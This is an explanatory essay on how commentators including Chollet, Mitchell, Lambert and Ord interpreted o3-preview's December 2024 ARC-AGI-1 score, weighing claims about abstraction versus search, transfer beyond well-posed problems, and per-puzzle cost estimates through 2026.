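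Mitchell cares how much computation a model uses because she thinks it reveals how the model solves a problem. In mid-2024 she wrote that strong human chess players examine few moves because they recognise the kind of position they face: "The better one is at abstraction, the less search one has to do." If a model needs a thousand attempts at a small puzzle, it may not have grasped the rule in the way a person does. She first described o3's approach as brute force, then withdrew the term because the model does not try possibilities blindly. She settled on "heuristic search", in which a trained network selects which possibilities to explore.

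Someone who expects AGI soon can reply that the method hardly matters if it works. One commenter on LessWrong, an internet forum that often discusses AI risk, pointed out that the chess computer Deep Blue checked 200 million moves a second when it beat Garry Kasparov, and "still won the game". If a future system outdoes scientists by trying more ideas than they can, few people will care that it has less insight.

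Mitchell, though, questioned whether such a system would work anywhere else. She cited a DeepMind program that scored very highly at the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks. When researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, the program did dramatically worse. It seemed to have learned which actions went with which patterns of pixels, without any general idea of a paddle or a ball. To find out whether o3 was different, Mitchell wanted researchers to test it on variants of the puzzles and on the same concepts outside ARC, and to study how it reached its answers.

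She had raised the objection before o3's result. In *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI*, from March 2023, she noted that the best programs in the first competition had searched through ready-made grid operations instead of forming concepts. In 2024 she criticised Greenblatt's program-writing system for violating the spirit of the challenge. She also warned of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when people make it their target.

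In 2023 Mitchell wrote that the puzzles, being visual, did not suit text-only language models. She doubted that larger models would solve them, even ones that could process images. But o3-preview solved most of them from rows of digits. She had also written that a system able to solve ARC problems "in general" would be a significant step towards humanlike abstraction, so by her own standard the result should have counted for something. She said in 2024 that a win by search would disappoint her, but she meant search built for one domain, and OpenAI also used o3 for programming and mathematics.

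### From problems with right answers to open-ended work

The most detailed skeptical argument came from the LessWrong discussion thread *o3*. One commenter asked whether the advance would carry over to real-world tasks or remain in "the domain of extremely well-posed problems". A problem is well posed if its statement contains everything the solver needs and determines what counts as a right answer. ARC puzzles, programming contest problems and FrontierMath problems are all well posed, but most jobs include a good deal of work that isn't.

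The argument rests on how OpenAI trained the model. Reinforcement learning needs a signal that distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. A computer can supply that signal for a program by running tests, and for a mathematics problem by comparing the answer with the known one, but it has no such check for a business plan. A commenter suggested that a model trained this way in effect absorbs the checker, and so becomes less likely to write an invalid step. That would make it much better at mathematics, but not necessarily at planning.

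The same commenter used a simple model to argue that more attempts help only as long as the system can recognise the best one. Let *Q* be the true quality of an attempt, from 0 to 100, and suppose the system estimates it as *Q* + *e*, where *e* is its error. If the two best attempts have qualities of 99.6 and 99.4, a system with errors of about 0.5 can hardly tell them apart, while one with errors of about 0.05 reliably picks the better. For illustration, the commenter guessed at errors of 0.00001 for mathematics, 0.0001 for programming and 0.1 for less checkable subjects.

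The commenter later added that o3 might simply take a majority vote among its attempts rather than judge them. But voting also depends on well-posed problems. Suppose the right grid comes up in 20% of attempts, and no single wrong grid comes up in more than 5%. Six attempts will contain the right grid at least twice only about a third of the time. Among 1,024 attempts, the right grid will appear about 205 times and the most common wrong grid at most about 50 times, so the right grid is almost certain to win the vote. Voting can't choose between business plans, because no two will match word for word.

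Another commenter compared ARC to chess, where examining huge numbers of moves was enough to beat the best players. The same approach failed in Go because the possibilities multiply too fast, and the commenter thought they multiply even faster in the open-ended world. The comparison supports skepticism less than it seems to, because DeepMind's AlphaGo later beat the best Go players by using a trained network to select which moves to explore, and o3 also combines training with heavy computation when it answers. However, every game of Go ends in a clear win or loss, which gave AlphaGo a kind of training signal that open-ended work lacks.

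The evidence on transfer was thin in December 2024. Commenters reported, as an informal impression, that o1 was far better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at mathematics but at best about equal outside such subjects. Mowshowitz quotes an earlier New York Times article about o1 that made the same objection, describing the training method as working only in areas with a firm distinction between right and wrong. He answered that the method works best there, but that this "doesn't mean it's the only place that works".

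Commenters suggested ways this kind of training might work elsewhere. A model could grade its own business plans and train on the ones it rated highest, or developers could train a second model to predict how human readers would rate a piece of writing. Practice in mathematics might also give a model a general sense of which lines of thought are promising. These were all possibilities in 2024, and o3's scores could not show which would succeed.

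Skeptics had more trouble dismissing SWE-bench Verified, because its tasks come from real software projects. One answered that about 90% of the tasks would each take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Longer jobs also require more reliability. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and doesn't correct its errors will complete a 20-step job correctly only about 36% of the time. One commenter had lengthened their AGI timeline partly because of reliability, but still expected AI to speed up AI research.

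Mowshowitz's argument from coding depends on that exception, but AI research is only partly well posed. A computer can measure whether an experiment improved a model's score, but it can't as easily check whether the experiment was worth running.

Skeptics and believers at least agreed on what to test. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra wondered whether o3 could work for a long time on projects with poor feedback without going badly wrong, and how well it would plan a wedding. Mowshowitz predicted that o3 would plan a fine wedding with the right tools, but that the hard part would be finding out what the couple wanted. As far as he knew, no one had tried. Skeptics on LessWrong proposed testing whether o3 could run a profitable business, or design a physical device and improve it after watching it work.

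### What skeptics have to assume

Mowshowitz agreed with Marcus that o3 was not AGI, but it takes more evidence to conclude that AGI was no nearer. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* outlines a broader argument that it associates with Marcus: larger models bring diminishing returns, companies may never get around the limits, and superintelligence is therefore unlikely to arrive soon. The o3 result doesn't challenge the claim about diminishing returns, and Mowshowitz conceded that simply making models bigger had begun to give unimpressive results. It does challenge the claim that companies may never get around the limits, since OpenAI had found another way to improve its models. Marcus wrote after the announcement that he was not saying AGI would never come.

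The assumptions below follow the same order as those behind the short-timeline reading.

| Auxiliary assumption | Stated in December 2024? |
|---|---|
| Practice on the public puzzles accounts for much of the score | Suggested by Marcus; left open by Mitchell |
| The score reflects search in a small, tidy domain more than abstraction | Yes, by LessWrong commenters; raised as a question by Mitchell |
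| Progress will not continue at the apparent pace from o1 to o3 | Partly, by a LessWrong commenter who thought o1 had existed for over a year |
| The cost of running such models will stay too high | Only for the present, by Marcus |
| Skill in coding and mathematics neither carries over to open-ended work nor speeds up AI research enough to matter | The first half, by LessWrong commenters; the second half mostly left unsaid |
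| The remaining barriers are at least as hard as the one that fell | Marcus called them unsolved, without estimating how long they would last |

The skeptical case can stand even if some of its assumptions fail. If the remaining barriers are hard enough, AGI could be distant even if o3 solved every puzzle by genuine abstraction. But the claim that the barriers are that hard had no more direct support than the opposing claim. Marcus was right that many basic problems remained unsolved, but ARC-AGI-1 had just shown that this is a poor guide to how long they will stay unsolved.

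## Chollet's reading: a breakthrough, but not from scaling

Believers and skeptics could both quote Chollet. In the post that accompanied the scores, he called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" but wrote that he did not think it was AGI. He believed the result fitted his long-held argument about language models, while observers who expected AGI soon thought it refuted him. Who was right depends on what he had claimed before December 2024.

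### What he had said in June 2024

Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Chollet for his podcast in June 2024, on the day the competition opened, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Chollet distinguished two things that people call reasoning. In the first, a solver recognises a familiar type of problem, recalls the method and puts in the new numbers. In the second, the solver knows no method for the problem and has to build one on the spot from pieces of methods it does know. He thought language models could do only the first, which he called "program fetching".

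His example was the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said models could handle shifts of three or five places, which are common in online examples, but failed with nine. Anyone who understands the cipher finds nine no harder than three, so he concluded that the models had memorised particular cases.

Chollet rejected the idea that the models failed because they had trouble reading the grids. He said a model trained on some of the puzzles could solve small variations of them, so it could evidently read a grid and apply a rule. It failed when it had to find the rule for an unfamiliar puzzle. Bober-Irizar later found that models do much worse on enlarged grids, which suggests that Chollet dismissed the grid-reading explanation too quickly.

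Patel offered a counterexample. Google had given its Gemini 1.5 model a dictionary and a grammar book for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model could then translate into it. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its vast training data. Patel complained that whenever a model coped with something new, Chollet called it interpolation, meaning that the model had filled in a gap between examples it already knew. An explanation that flexible is hard to refute. But Chollet also gave a reply that made his theory testable. He said that if Patel were right, language models would do very well on ARC.

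Patel therefore asked what would follow if a model scored 80% within a year. Chollet doubted that one would. When asked whether such a score would put the field on track for AGI, he answered, "Quite possibly, yes", provided that the developers had not trained the model to anticipate the test. He explained that a developer could cheat by making hundreds of thousands of puzzles by hand and using a program to turn them into hundreds of millions of variations, some of which would overlap with the hidden puzzles. He did not object to a language model writing and running code. He expected that a system that solved ARC using only core knowledge would be a "huge milestone", though not necessarily AGI.

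He was also impressed by Jack Cole, a competitor whose small language model had reached about 35% with test-time training. Chollet said the approach would score 1% or 2% without that step. Cole had also trained his model on millions of generated puzzles, which Chollet liked much less. Still, six months before o3, Chollet was already saying that a language model could do well on ARC if it could adapt while working on a puzzle.

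Chollet expected the best systems to combine language models with program search, the method behind the 2020 winner. Program search can find a rule from one or two examples, but the number of possible programs grows quickly. With 100 operations to choose from, there are 10 billion programs of five steps. Chollet wanted a neural network to suggest promising steps and judge half-finished programs. If it could narrow the choice to three operations at each step, only 243 programs would remain.

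In the exchange most relevant to o3, Patel described friends who expected AGI within a couple of years. They thought developers would use reinforcement learning to encourage lines of reasoning that ended in correct answers, and that this would be relatively straightforward. Chollet agreed that experience would settle the question, but his intuition was that deliberate reasoning was "the very hard and unobvious part". He said scaling up memory was the easy part.

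Three months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it said it had trained in much the way Patel's friends described. Three months after that, o3-preview passed 80%. Chollet had not predicted when someone would solve the hard part, so none of his forecasts failed outright, but the friends had judged its difficulty better than he had.

### The program-search account

In the post that ARC Prize published in December, Chollet explained why o3 had succeeded where GPT-4o had failed. He still described a language model as a store of small programs, but wrote that a system facing a new task also has to combine stored programs into one that fits. Earlier models could not do this, he wrote, and "the o series of models fixes that".

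In Chollet's view, the chain of thought is the new program. Willison's puzzle of blue squares, for example, combines drawing lines with recolouring rectangles. A language model's training data may include many examples of each operation but none of the two together. A model that reasons in text can combine them by writing out the steps and then following them, which a model that answers immediately can't do.

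Chollet suggested that o3 would start many chains of thought for each puzzle, and that a second model, the evaluator, would judge which were promising. The system would extend those and back up when a line of reasoning led nowhere. He acknowledged that this account was speculation. He compared the process with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which explores a branching tree of possible moves. He thought this kind of search explained why o3 could use tens of millions of tokens on one puzzle.

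This was close to the system he had recommended in June, but he saw two important differences. He had wanted programs that a computer can run and check against the demonstrations, like those in Greenblatt's system. A computer can't run a chain of thought this way, so Chollet thought o3 relied on the evaluator, which might misjudge reasoning about unfamiliar problems. He also thought o3 depended on examples of reasoning that human experts had written or labelled, whereas AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself.

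This account let Chollet keep his theory that language models could not adapt to new problems. o3 seemed to have adapted, but he denied that it was a language model of the kind he meant. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote. On this reading, the years in which larger models barely improved on ARC supported his theory, and so did the sudden rise in scores when OpenAI tried a different approach.

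Chollet had described a similar hybrid in June and said that something like it would solve ARC, so his explanation was more than an excuse made up after the fact. He had also warned in advance that a high score might come from training on similar puzzles, and he knew that o3-preview had trained on 300 public ones. It would have been easier to withhold judgement on those grounds, but he told readers that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered.

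The weakness is that he put o3 in a different class from earlier models based on a guess about its design. In *o3 solves AIME, GPQA, Codeforces*, *AI News*, an automated digest of online discussion, reports that he had earlier made a similar argument about o1, saying that calling it purely a language model was like calling AlphaGo a "convnet", a type of neural network often used on images. AlphaGo contained convnets, but it chose its moves by running a search that used them. The comparison holds only if o1 and o3 also had an important component outside the language model.

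### Was there anything around the language model?

McAleese's post, which *OpenAI announces new o3 model* (2024) reproduces, credited further reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's researchers did not describe any tree search. Like Chollet, The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* likened the models to AlphaGo, but its reason was that both had improved through repeated practice towards a clearly defined goal. This comparison is about training, so it does not require o3 to use tree search when it answers.

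After quoting Chollet's account, Willison wrote that he was unsure whether o3 "even qualifies as an LLM [large language model] any more". He seems to have based this doubt on Chollet's description, so it is not independent support for Chollet.

Lambert once held a view close to Chollet's. When o1 came out, he thought it generated several possible next steps at each point in its reasoning and a verifier chose among them. He abandoned this view in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), published on Interconnects sixteen days before the o3 announcement. There he worked out how OpenAI could have built o1 without such a search.

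In Lambert's version, the model learns from its successes on checkable problems. When an attempt fails, another language model can find where the reasoning went wrong and write a better next step, so that the first model also sees how to recover. After enough of this training, the model corrects itself within a single chain of thought. Lambert's team had seen hints of this self-correction in Tulu 3, a model they trained by rewarding only correct outcomes. When they let the training run unusually long, the model began to write phrases such as "wait, let me check that".

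OpenAI had published a chart in which o1's accuracy rose with the amount of computation it used to answer, and many people took this as a sign that o1 was using search. Lambert showed that a researcher could make the same chart with a plain language model by asking it each question many times, sorting the answers by the length of their reasoning, and plotting the accuracy of each group.

He also quoted a statement from OpenAI that its researchers had found a model could do better by developing its own chains of thought through reinforcement learning than by learning from chains that people wrote. If this was also true of o3, the model depended less on human reasoning than Chollet supposed, and its training was more like AlphaZero's.

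After the o3 announcement, Lambert wrote on Interconnects that the only evidence that o3 used tree search was hearsay. He thought the simplest explanation was that OpenAI had scaled up the design and training method it used for o1. He called Chollet's guess misguided but understandable, and admitted that he had made the same mistake. His own account was also an inference, and he acknowledged that he was uncertain about the details.

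ARC Prize's token counts help separate the two views. In the high-compute run, o3-preview used about 57 million tokens per puzzle, which Chollet explained by an enormous search. In the low-compute run, it used about 335,000 per puzzle, spread over six samples, and still scored 75.7%. Most of the rise from o1's 32% therefore came without the enormous search, unless the counts left out reasoning that the system had discarded. The high-compute run's extra 1,018 samples added about 12 points. The system may still have used an evaluator, but on these figures it appears less important to the result than Chollet's description suggests.

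### What his theory loses if Lambert is right

Chollet's idea of recombination did not depend on tree search or an evaluator. Within a single long chain of thought, a model can try one rule, reject it when it fails on the second demonstration, and try another. It would be searching in a loose sense, and putting together a procedure that it had not stored. Chollet wrote that tree search was only one way to combine knowledge during a task. He named test-time training as another, so the MIT group's result was also consistent with his view.

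The theory he defended in June included a narrower and a broader claim, though, and o3's result affects them differently. The narrower claim was that developers would not reach AGI by training ever larger models on more text. That claim still stands, since GPT-4o scored 5% after years of such growth. But Lambert suspected that o3 used an underlying language model two to five times larger than o1's, in which case some of the gain may have come from ordinary scaling.

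Chollet's broader claim was that the limitation is built into this kind of model. He told Patel that a language model is "a big parametric curve", a function that developers fit to data by adjusting its settings. He said such a function can only handle cases close to its training data, and going further would take "a different type of model". When Patel said that self-driving cars were not AGI, Chollet answered that they were the same type of model, because they too used transformers, the neural-network design behind modern language models. By that standard, a transformer with more reinforcement learning is still the same type of model. If Lambert is right about o3, Chollet's broader claim was false, or at least much too strong.

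Chollet's December slogan, "Architecture is everything", obscures this difference. Engineers usually use "architecture" to mean the structure of the neural network, which OpenAI had not changed, according to Lambert. Chollet seems to have meant everything the system does to produce an answer, including writing a chain of thought. In that sense, the architecture had changed a great deal since GPT-4 but hardly at all since o1.

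Later information favours Lambert, although it concerns the released o3 and not the preview that took the test. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, a chart OpenAI showed at the April 2025 release implies that the final o3 used ten times as much computation as o1 for reasoning training. Epoch AI inferred what the chart's axis measured, because the presenters did not explain it. Lambert gave the same factor of ten in ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War*, and added that OpenAI staff expected the cost of this stage to become at least comparable to that of the initial training on text. So the released model fits the description "more of the same training". Neither source establishes how the preview turned 1,024 samples into an answer.

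### Whether it matters that he was wrong

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI timelines are a regular topic, discussed the question within days. One commenter had found Chollet's case against language models fairly convincing, mainly because he backed it with a test that no model could pass. The o3 result greatly changed this person's view. The commenter noted that Chollet had not admitted a mistake and had presented o3 as fundamentally different, but thought people should take the model just as seriously either way, because a system that could adapt now existed, whether OpenAI had invented a new kind of system or an old kind had learned to adapt.

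A second commenter defended Chollet, arguing that counting o3 as a success for scaling was a rhetorical trick because the earlier debate had been about larger models and more text. This commenter also saw unsolved problems with planning, long projects and lasting memory, and still expected AGI in the 2030s. The first commenter accepted that Chollet might still be right about simple scaling, but had previously given a significant probability to AGI being impossible this century, so the 2030s seemed close by comparison. The first commenter suggested that Chollet's mistake, if he had made one, was to exaggerate how far away the necessary new ideas were.

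The fairest criticism of Chollet seems to be that someone who believed in June 2024 that AGI needed a major new idea, one that might take decades, should have shortened their timeline when it apparently arrived within six months. This applies whether or not they called the idea scaling.

The label matters more for predicting future progress. If o3 came from a method that improves steadily with more training, developers can expect further gains by spending more, at least for a while. If it came from a new idea, overcoming the next obstacle may require another new idea, and nobody can say how long that will take. Chollet wrote in December that further progress would depend on new ideas, while Brown expected the existing trend to continue.

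The same question came up in the forum post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, about a talk he gave in August 2024. He argued there that apparent progress on the models' weak points often came from human annotators, who patched individual failures without fixing the cause. A reader asked how much of this was out of date now that Chollet had acknowledged a breakthrough. The person who had posted the talk thought it was as relevant as ever, and cited a March 2025 survey of 475 AI experts, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is weaker support than it seems, because by then "current approaches" could include reasoning models such as o3, which Chollet regarded as a departure from the approach he had criticised.

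### How close he thought AGI was

On 6 January 2025 Chollet posted a more restrained assessment on Bluesky. He called ARC-AGI-1 the simplest test he could design of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A system that passes has "non-zero fluid intelligence", he wrote, but passing reveals little about how intelligent the system is or how close it comes to a human.

Chollet, the test's author, now agreed that a model had at least some of the ability he had said language models lacked. People who expected AGI soon could welcome that part of his reading and argue that the only question left was how fast the ability would grow. Skeptics could answer that it might stay limited.

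Chollet's statement also plays down the test. He added that a system that fails it has almost no ability to adapt. But the typical paid participant scored about 60%, well short of the prize threshold, and these people can clearly adapt. His remark makes sense for scores near zero, such as GPT-3's. It is harder to apply between o1-preview's 18% and o3-preview's 87.5%, where scores rise gradually and there is no obvious point at which fluid intelligence appears.

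Chollet put no date on AGI in the June interview or the December post, so readers have to infer his estimate from what he thought was missing. In June he said AI had memory but "we don't have the intelligence yet", and he called language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. He also blamed OpenAI for setting the field back by perhaps five to ten years, because it had made leading laboratories secretive and drawn nearly everyone into work on language models. Six months later he credited OpenAI with fixing the "fundamental limitation" of those models. If reasoning was the hard part, as he had said in June, AGI should have looked much closer to him in December, though the January statement limits how much closer without giving a figure.

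His view of scaling changed less. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, a talk for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale training on existing data "has plateaued on true generalization". According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he thought the field was moving towards systems that adapt to new problems and work out their own solutions, much as programmers do. In 2024 he had complained that hardly anyone was working on such systems.

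In March 2026 ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must explore small interactive worlds instead of completing grids. A Fast Company Middle East interview with Chollet presented the new test as a continuation of his old argument that current models handled unfamiliar situations poorly. By then he was arguing about how well models could adapt, whereas in June 2024 he had doubted that they could adapt at all.

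## Whether the cost counts against the result

Someone who agreed with Chollet that o3-preview could adapt to new puzzles might still object to how much it cost to run on them. OpenAI never set a price for the preview, so every dollar figure for the December test is an estimate. ARC Prize has since raised its estimate for the same test tenfold and then cut it by more than four-fifths.

### Three prices for the same tokens

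ARC Prize knew how many tokens o3-preview had produced on the 100 semi-private puzzles: 33.5 million in the low-compute run and 5.7 billion in the high-compute run. It converted these counts to dollars using the prices of other OpenAI models. Its December 2024 figures work out at about $60 per million tokens, which was the price of o1. On 24 March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time, and on 10 December 2025 to the price of o3-pro.

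| Price borrowed from | In use from | Per million tokens | Low-compute run, per puzzle | High-compute run, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 20 December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| o1-pro | 24 March 2025 | about $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| o3-pro | 10 December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

Press figures differ slightly because of rounding. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* puts the first estimate for the high-compute run at about $3,400, while Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (2025) gives $3,000, rising to $30,000.

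Knoop defended the March increase by telling TechCrunch that o1-pro was "a closer comparison of true o3 cost" because of how much computation o3 used while answering. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reprints the remark. His reason is open to doubt because the token count already includes all 6 or all 1,024 samples. If o1-pro's high price covers extra attempts that the customer never sees, applying that price to o3-preview's full token count charges for the extra attempts twice.

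ARC Prize updated only part of its table in December 2025. The row for the low-compute run on the public set still shows $167 a puzzle, which is based on o1-pro's price. At $80 per million tokens, that run's 111 million tokens would cost about $22 a puzzle. The printed rows therefore make the public puzzles look six times as expensive as the semi-private ones, when they cost slightly less.

Some early totals were also too high. At the low-compute run's price per token, the high-compute run cost about $570,000 for the 400 public puzzles and $342,000 for the 100 semi-private ones, or about $912,000 in all. Willison estimated about $1.15 million for the public set alone. He multiplied the low-compute cost of $6,677 by 172, ARC Prize's figure for the difference in computation, but the high-compute run used only 86 times as many tokens. Mitchell wrote of more than $1 million "to solve 100 little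 puzzles", which is more than the estimate for all 500.

### More attempts, not longer ones

The extra money spent on the high-compute run paid for more attempts rather than longer reasoning. On the semi-private set, samples averaged about 56,000 tokens in both runs.

The high-compute run used about 172 times as much computation as the low-compute run and scored 11.8 points higher on the semi-private set. At the latest price, the low-compute run cost about $35 for each puzzle it solved, and each additional puzzle solved by the high-compute run cost about $38,000.

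OpenAI probably could not have solved the remaining puzzles by paying for more samples. If it chose answers by majority vote, as Mitchell and Lambert both supposed, more samples give a better estimate of how often the model produces each answer, but don't change which answers it produces most often. Suppose that on one puzzle the model produces the right grid in 20% of its attempts and each of two wrong grids in 30%. The rules allow two answers. With six samples, the right grid will sometimes reach the top two by luck, but with 1,024 samples it almost never will.

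### Ord's objection to the charts

In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, January 2025), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, examined how OpenAI and ARC Prize had presented such results. Their charts plot score against cost, with cost on a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each equal step to the right multiplies the cost by the same amount. A logarithmic scale usually goes on the vertical axis, where it makes explosive growth look steady, but on the horizontal axis it has the opposite effect. A straight line that climbs gently looks like healthy progress, but it means that each further gain costs several times as much as the last.

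o3-preview's two runs show how steep this is. A gain of 11.8 points for 171 times the tokens is about 5 points for each tenfold increase. If that rate held, the last 12.5 points would take another 230-fold increase, and a single puzzle would cost about $1 million.

Ord called exponentially rising costs "the characteristic signature of brute force", meaning that costs usually rise this way when someone tries the same basic approach over and over. He added that refined methods sometimes have exponential costs too, so the curve does not prove anything.

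For an example of real brute force, he turned to the 2024 paper *Large Language Monkeys*, in which researchers ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Between scores of about 20% and 80%, those results also made a nearly straight line on a logarithmic cost axis. To see why, suppose a model solves some problems in one attempt out of 10, others in one out of 100, and others in one out of 1,000. Ten attempts will solve about two-thirds of the first group, 100 attempts about two-thirds of the second, and so on. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds roughly one more group.

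Ord therefore could not tell from OpenAI's chart whether o1 did better than brute force. He guessed that it did, because otherwise OpenAI would probably not have needed so long to develop it.

Ord also complained that nobody had published results for o1 and o3-preview at the same cost. The low-compute run of o3-preview used more than 10 times as much computation as o1 on its low setting, and the high-compute run used more than 1,000 times as much. The o3 results seemed to lie above the o1 trend, but Ord could not be sure, and an unknown part of the difference came from training on the public puzzles. To settle whether o3 improved on the trend, OpenAI would have had to run both models over an overlapping range of costs, and ideally add curves for brute force and for people.

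Ord thought the cost meant that progress had been slower than it seemed. Observers with short timelines had emphasized that o3 came three months after o1. Ord used an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by about a factor of 3 each year. Computation was also getting about 1.4 times cheaper each year, so he expected costs to fall about fourfold a year. o3-preview's high-compute run cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. Five years of fourfold reductions would cut costs by a factor of 1,024, enough to close that gap. He concluded that OpenAI had demonstrated performance that should become affordable in 2030, and that three months of progress did not account for the result.

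### Was it brute force?

One skeptic on LessWrong was blunter than Ord, taking the cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle as a sign of "brute force at extreme scale", which would work only on well-posed problems whose answers are easy to check.

In his December post, Chollet admitted that the cost was steep but wrote that the scores were not just a matter of applying brute-force computation to the test. He also conceded that plain enumeration, with no language model, could have scored up to 50% years earlier. Brute force can therefore solve some of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and a score near 50% would have been weak evidence of anything else.

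The low-compute run is the best evidence for Chollet's side. o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, which is not brute force in any ordinary sense. Another 1,018 attempts per puzzle added only 12 points, so o1, which scored 32%, probably could not have closed a gap of almost 44 points just by voting over a few more attempts. This comparison is rough, because extra attempts raise scores more in the middle of the scale than near the top, but the gap is large.

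Majority voting is also a poor way to apply brute force, because the right answer has to be among the system's most common ones, whereas a program that can check its answers needs to be right only once in 1,000 attempts. If OpenAI did use voting, o3-preview must have produced the right grid fairly often on most of the puzzles it solved, and the extra samples mainly reduced the effect of bad luck. The brute-force objection applies much more to the last 12 points of the score than to the first 75.7.

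Mitchell took a position between the two. She had withdrawn the term "brute force" but still objected to how much computation o3 needed. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* she asked for stricter limits on cost and running time in the next version of the test, or at least separate categories based on how much computation a system used.

A high cost does not show that a puzzle needed that much spending, because the number of tokens used depends partly on how the developer has set up the model. In ARC Prize's April 2025 tests of the released o3, the high setting consistently used more tokens than the medium setting on puzzles that both solved. The model's wrong answers also tended to be longer than its right ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme example, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning,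 while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons at greater length, used 138,000.

### What people charge

Chollet put the price of a human solver at about $5 a puzzle, the rate ARC Prize had paid, and said that a person uses only a few cents' worth of energy. At the latest price, o3-preview cost about 5 times as much per puzzle as a person did in its low-compute run, and about 900 times as much in its high-compute run.

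The $5 human cost is a little low. Participants in the human tests for ARC-AGI-2 received $5 a puzzle plus a fee of $115 to $150 for showing up, according to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. At 20 puzzles a visit, the total would be about $11 to $12.50 a puzzle. This doesn't change the comparison with the high-compute run, but it brings the cost of the low-compute run within a factor of 3 of the human cost.

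### Three forecasts about the price

Chollet expected the balance of cost and performance to improve "quite dramatically over the next few months and years", and advised readers to plan for systems like o3 to compete with human work fairly soon. Marcus's complaint about the expense was only about the cost as of December 2024. Ord expected the fall in cost to take years. His best guess was that AI systems would score above 88% on ARC-AGI at a human-level cost in less than six years, and he calculated that it would take about five.

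A commenter on LessWrong was the most explicit about what would prove them wrong. Another reader had pointed out that hiring an expert mathematician for each FrontierMath problem would probably have been cheaper than running o3. The commenter replied that once a model can solve such problems at all, the price will drop by orders of magnitude, and predicted, half in jest, that this would take five months. The commenter presumed that OpenAI had tested an unoptimised model because an early headline would attract more investment than the roughly $900,000 it could save by waiting half a year. But if nobody found a way to make the method far cheaper, the commenter promised "a massive update" against the approach of spending more computation on each answer.

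In the first few months, the evidence seemed to favour the skeptics. On 2 April, after ARC Prize had begun using o1-pro's price to estimate o3-preview's cost, Ord (2025) wrote that many people had told him the cost would soon fall, but it had risen tenfold. On the revised chart, o3-preview was barely above the o1 trend, and its training on the public puzzles could easily explain the difference. He calculated that in the high-compute run the model had written about 43 million words per puzzle, nearly as many as the Encyclopaedia Britannica, to solve puzzles that took his ten-year-old child about four minutes. He wrote that this was "*something* but not how intelligence solves the puzzle".

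The argument about price was weak because nothing had become more expensive. ARC Prize had replaced one guess with a higher one, and eight months later it replaced that with a third, much closer to the first. At the latest figure of $27 a puzzle, the low-compute run moves most of the way back to its position on the chart Ord first examined, where it seemed to beat the trend.

Ord also thought the high-compute run had disappeared from the chart because its new price exceeded a limit of $10,000 per puzzle. But the limit in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* applies to a whole run, and the high-compute run exceeded it at all three prices. At the o1-pro price, the low-compute run would have cost $20,000 (100 puzzles at $200 each), which is also over the limit, yet ARC Prize left that run on the chart.

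Ord did find one result more impressive than before. o3-mini, a smaller model, clearly beat the o1 trend with about a thousandth of o3-preview's computation. After OpenAI released o3, he noted that its medium setting kept about half of the preview's advantage over o1 at a much lower cost. Still, the released model's 53% was the best score ARC Prize had measured for any publicly available model by late April 2025. Four months after the announcement, no publicly available model matched o3-preview's 75.7%, so the commenter's five months were too few.

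### How far the price fell

The price of that score fell before the end of the year. The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov '25)* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for $0.49 a puzzle, compared with $200 for o3-preview, which makes Gemini about 400 times cheaper. Based on the o3-pro price that ARC Prize adopted three weeks later, Gemini was 54 times cheaper.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Its most expensive version, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle. ARC Prize, quoted in Willison's *GPT-5.2* (2025), compared this with o3's high-compute run a year earlier and called it an efficiency improvement of about 390 times. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) repeats the figure. In early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reportedly scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 a puzzle (Mowshowitz, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*).

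| Model | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, low-compute run | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| o3-preview, high-compute run | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

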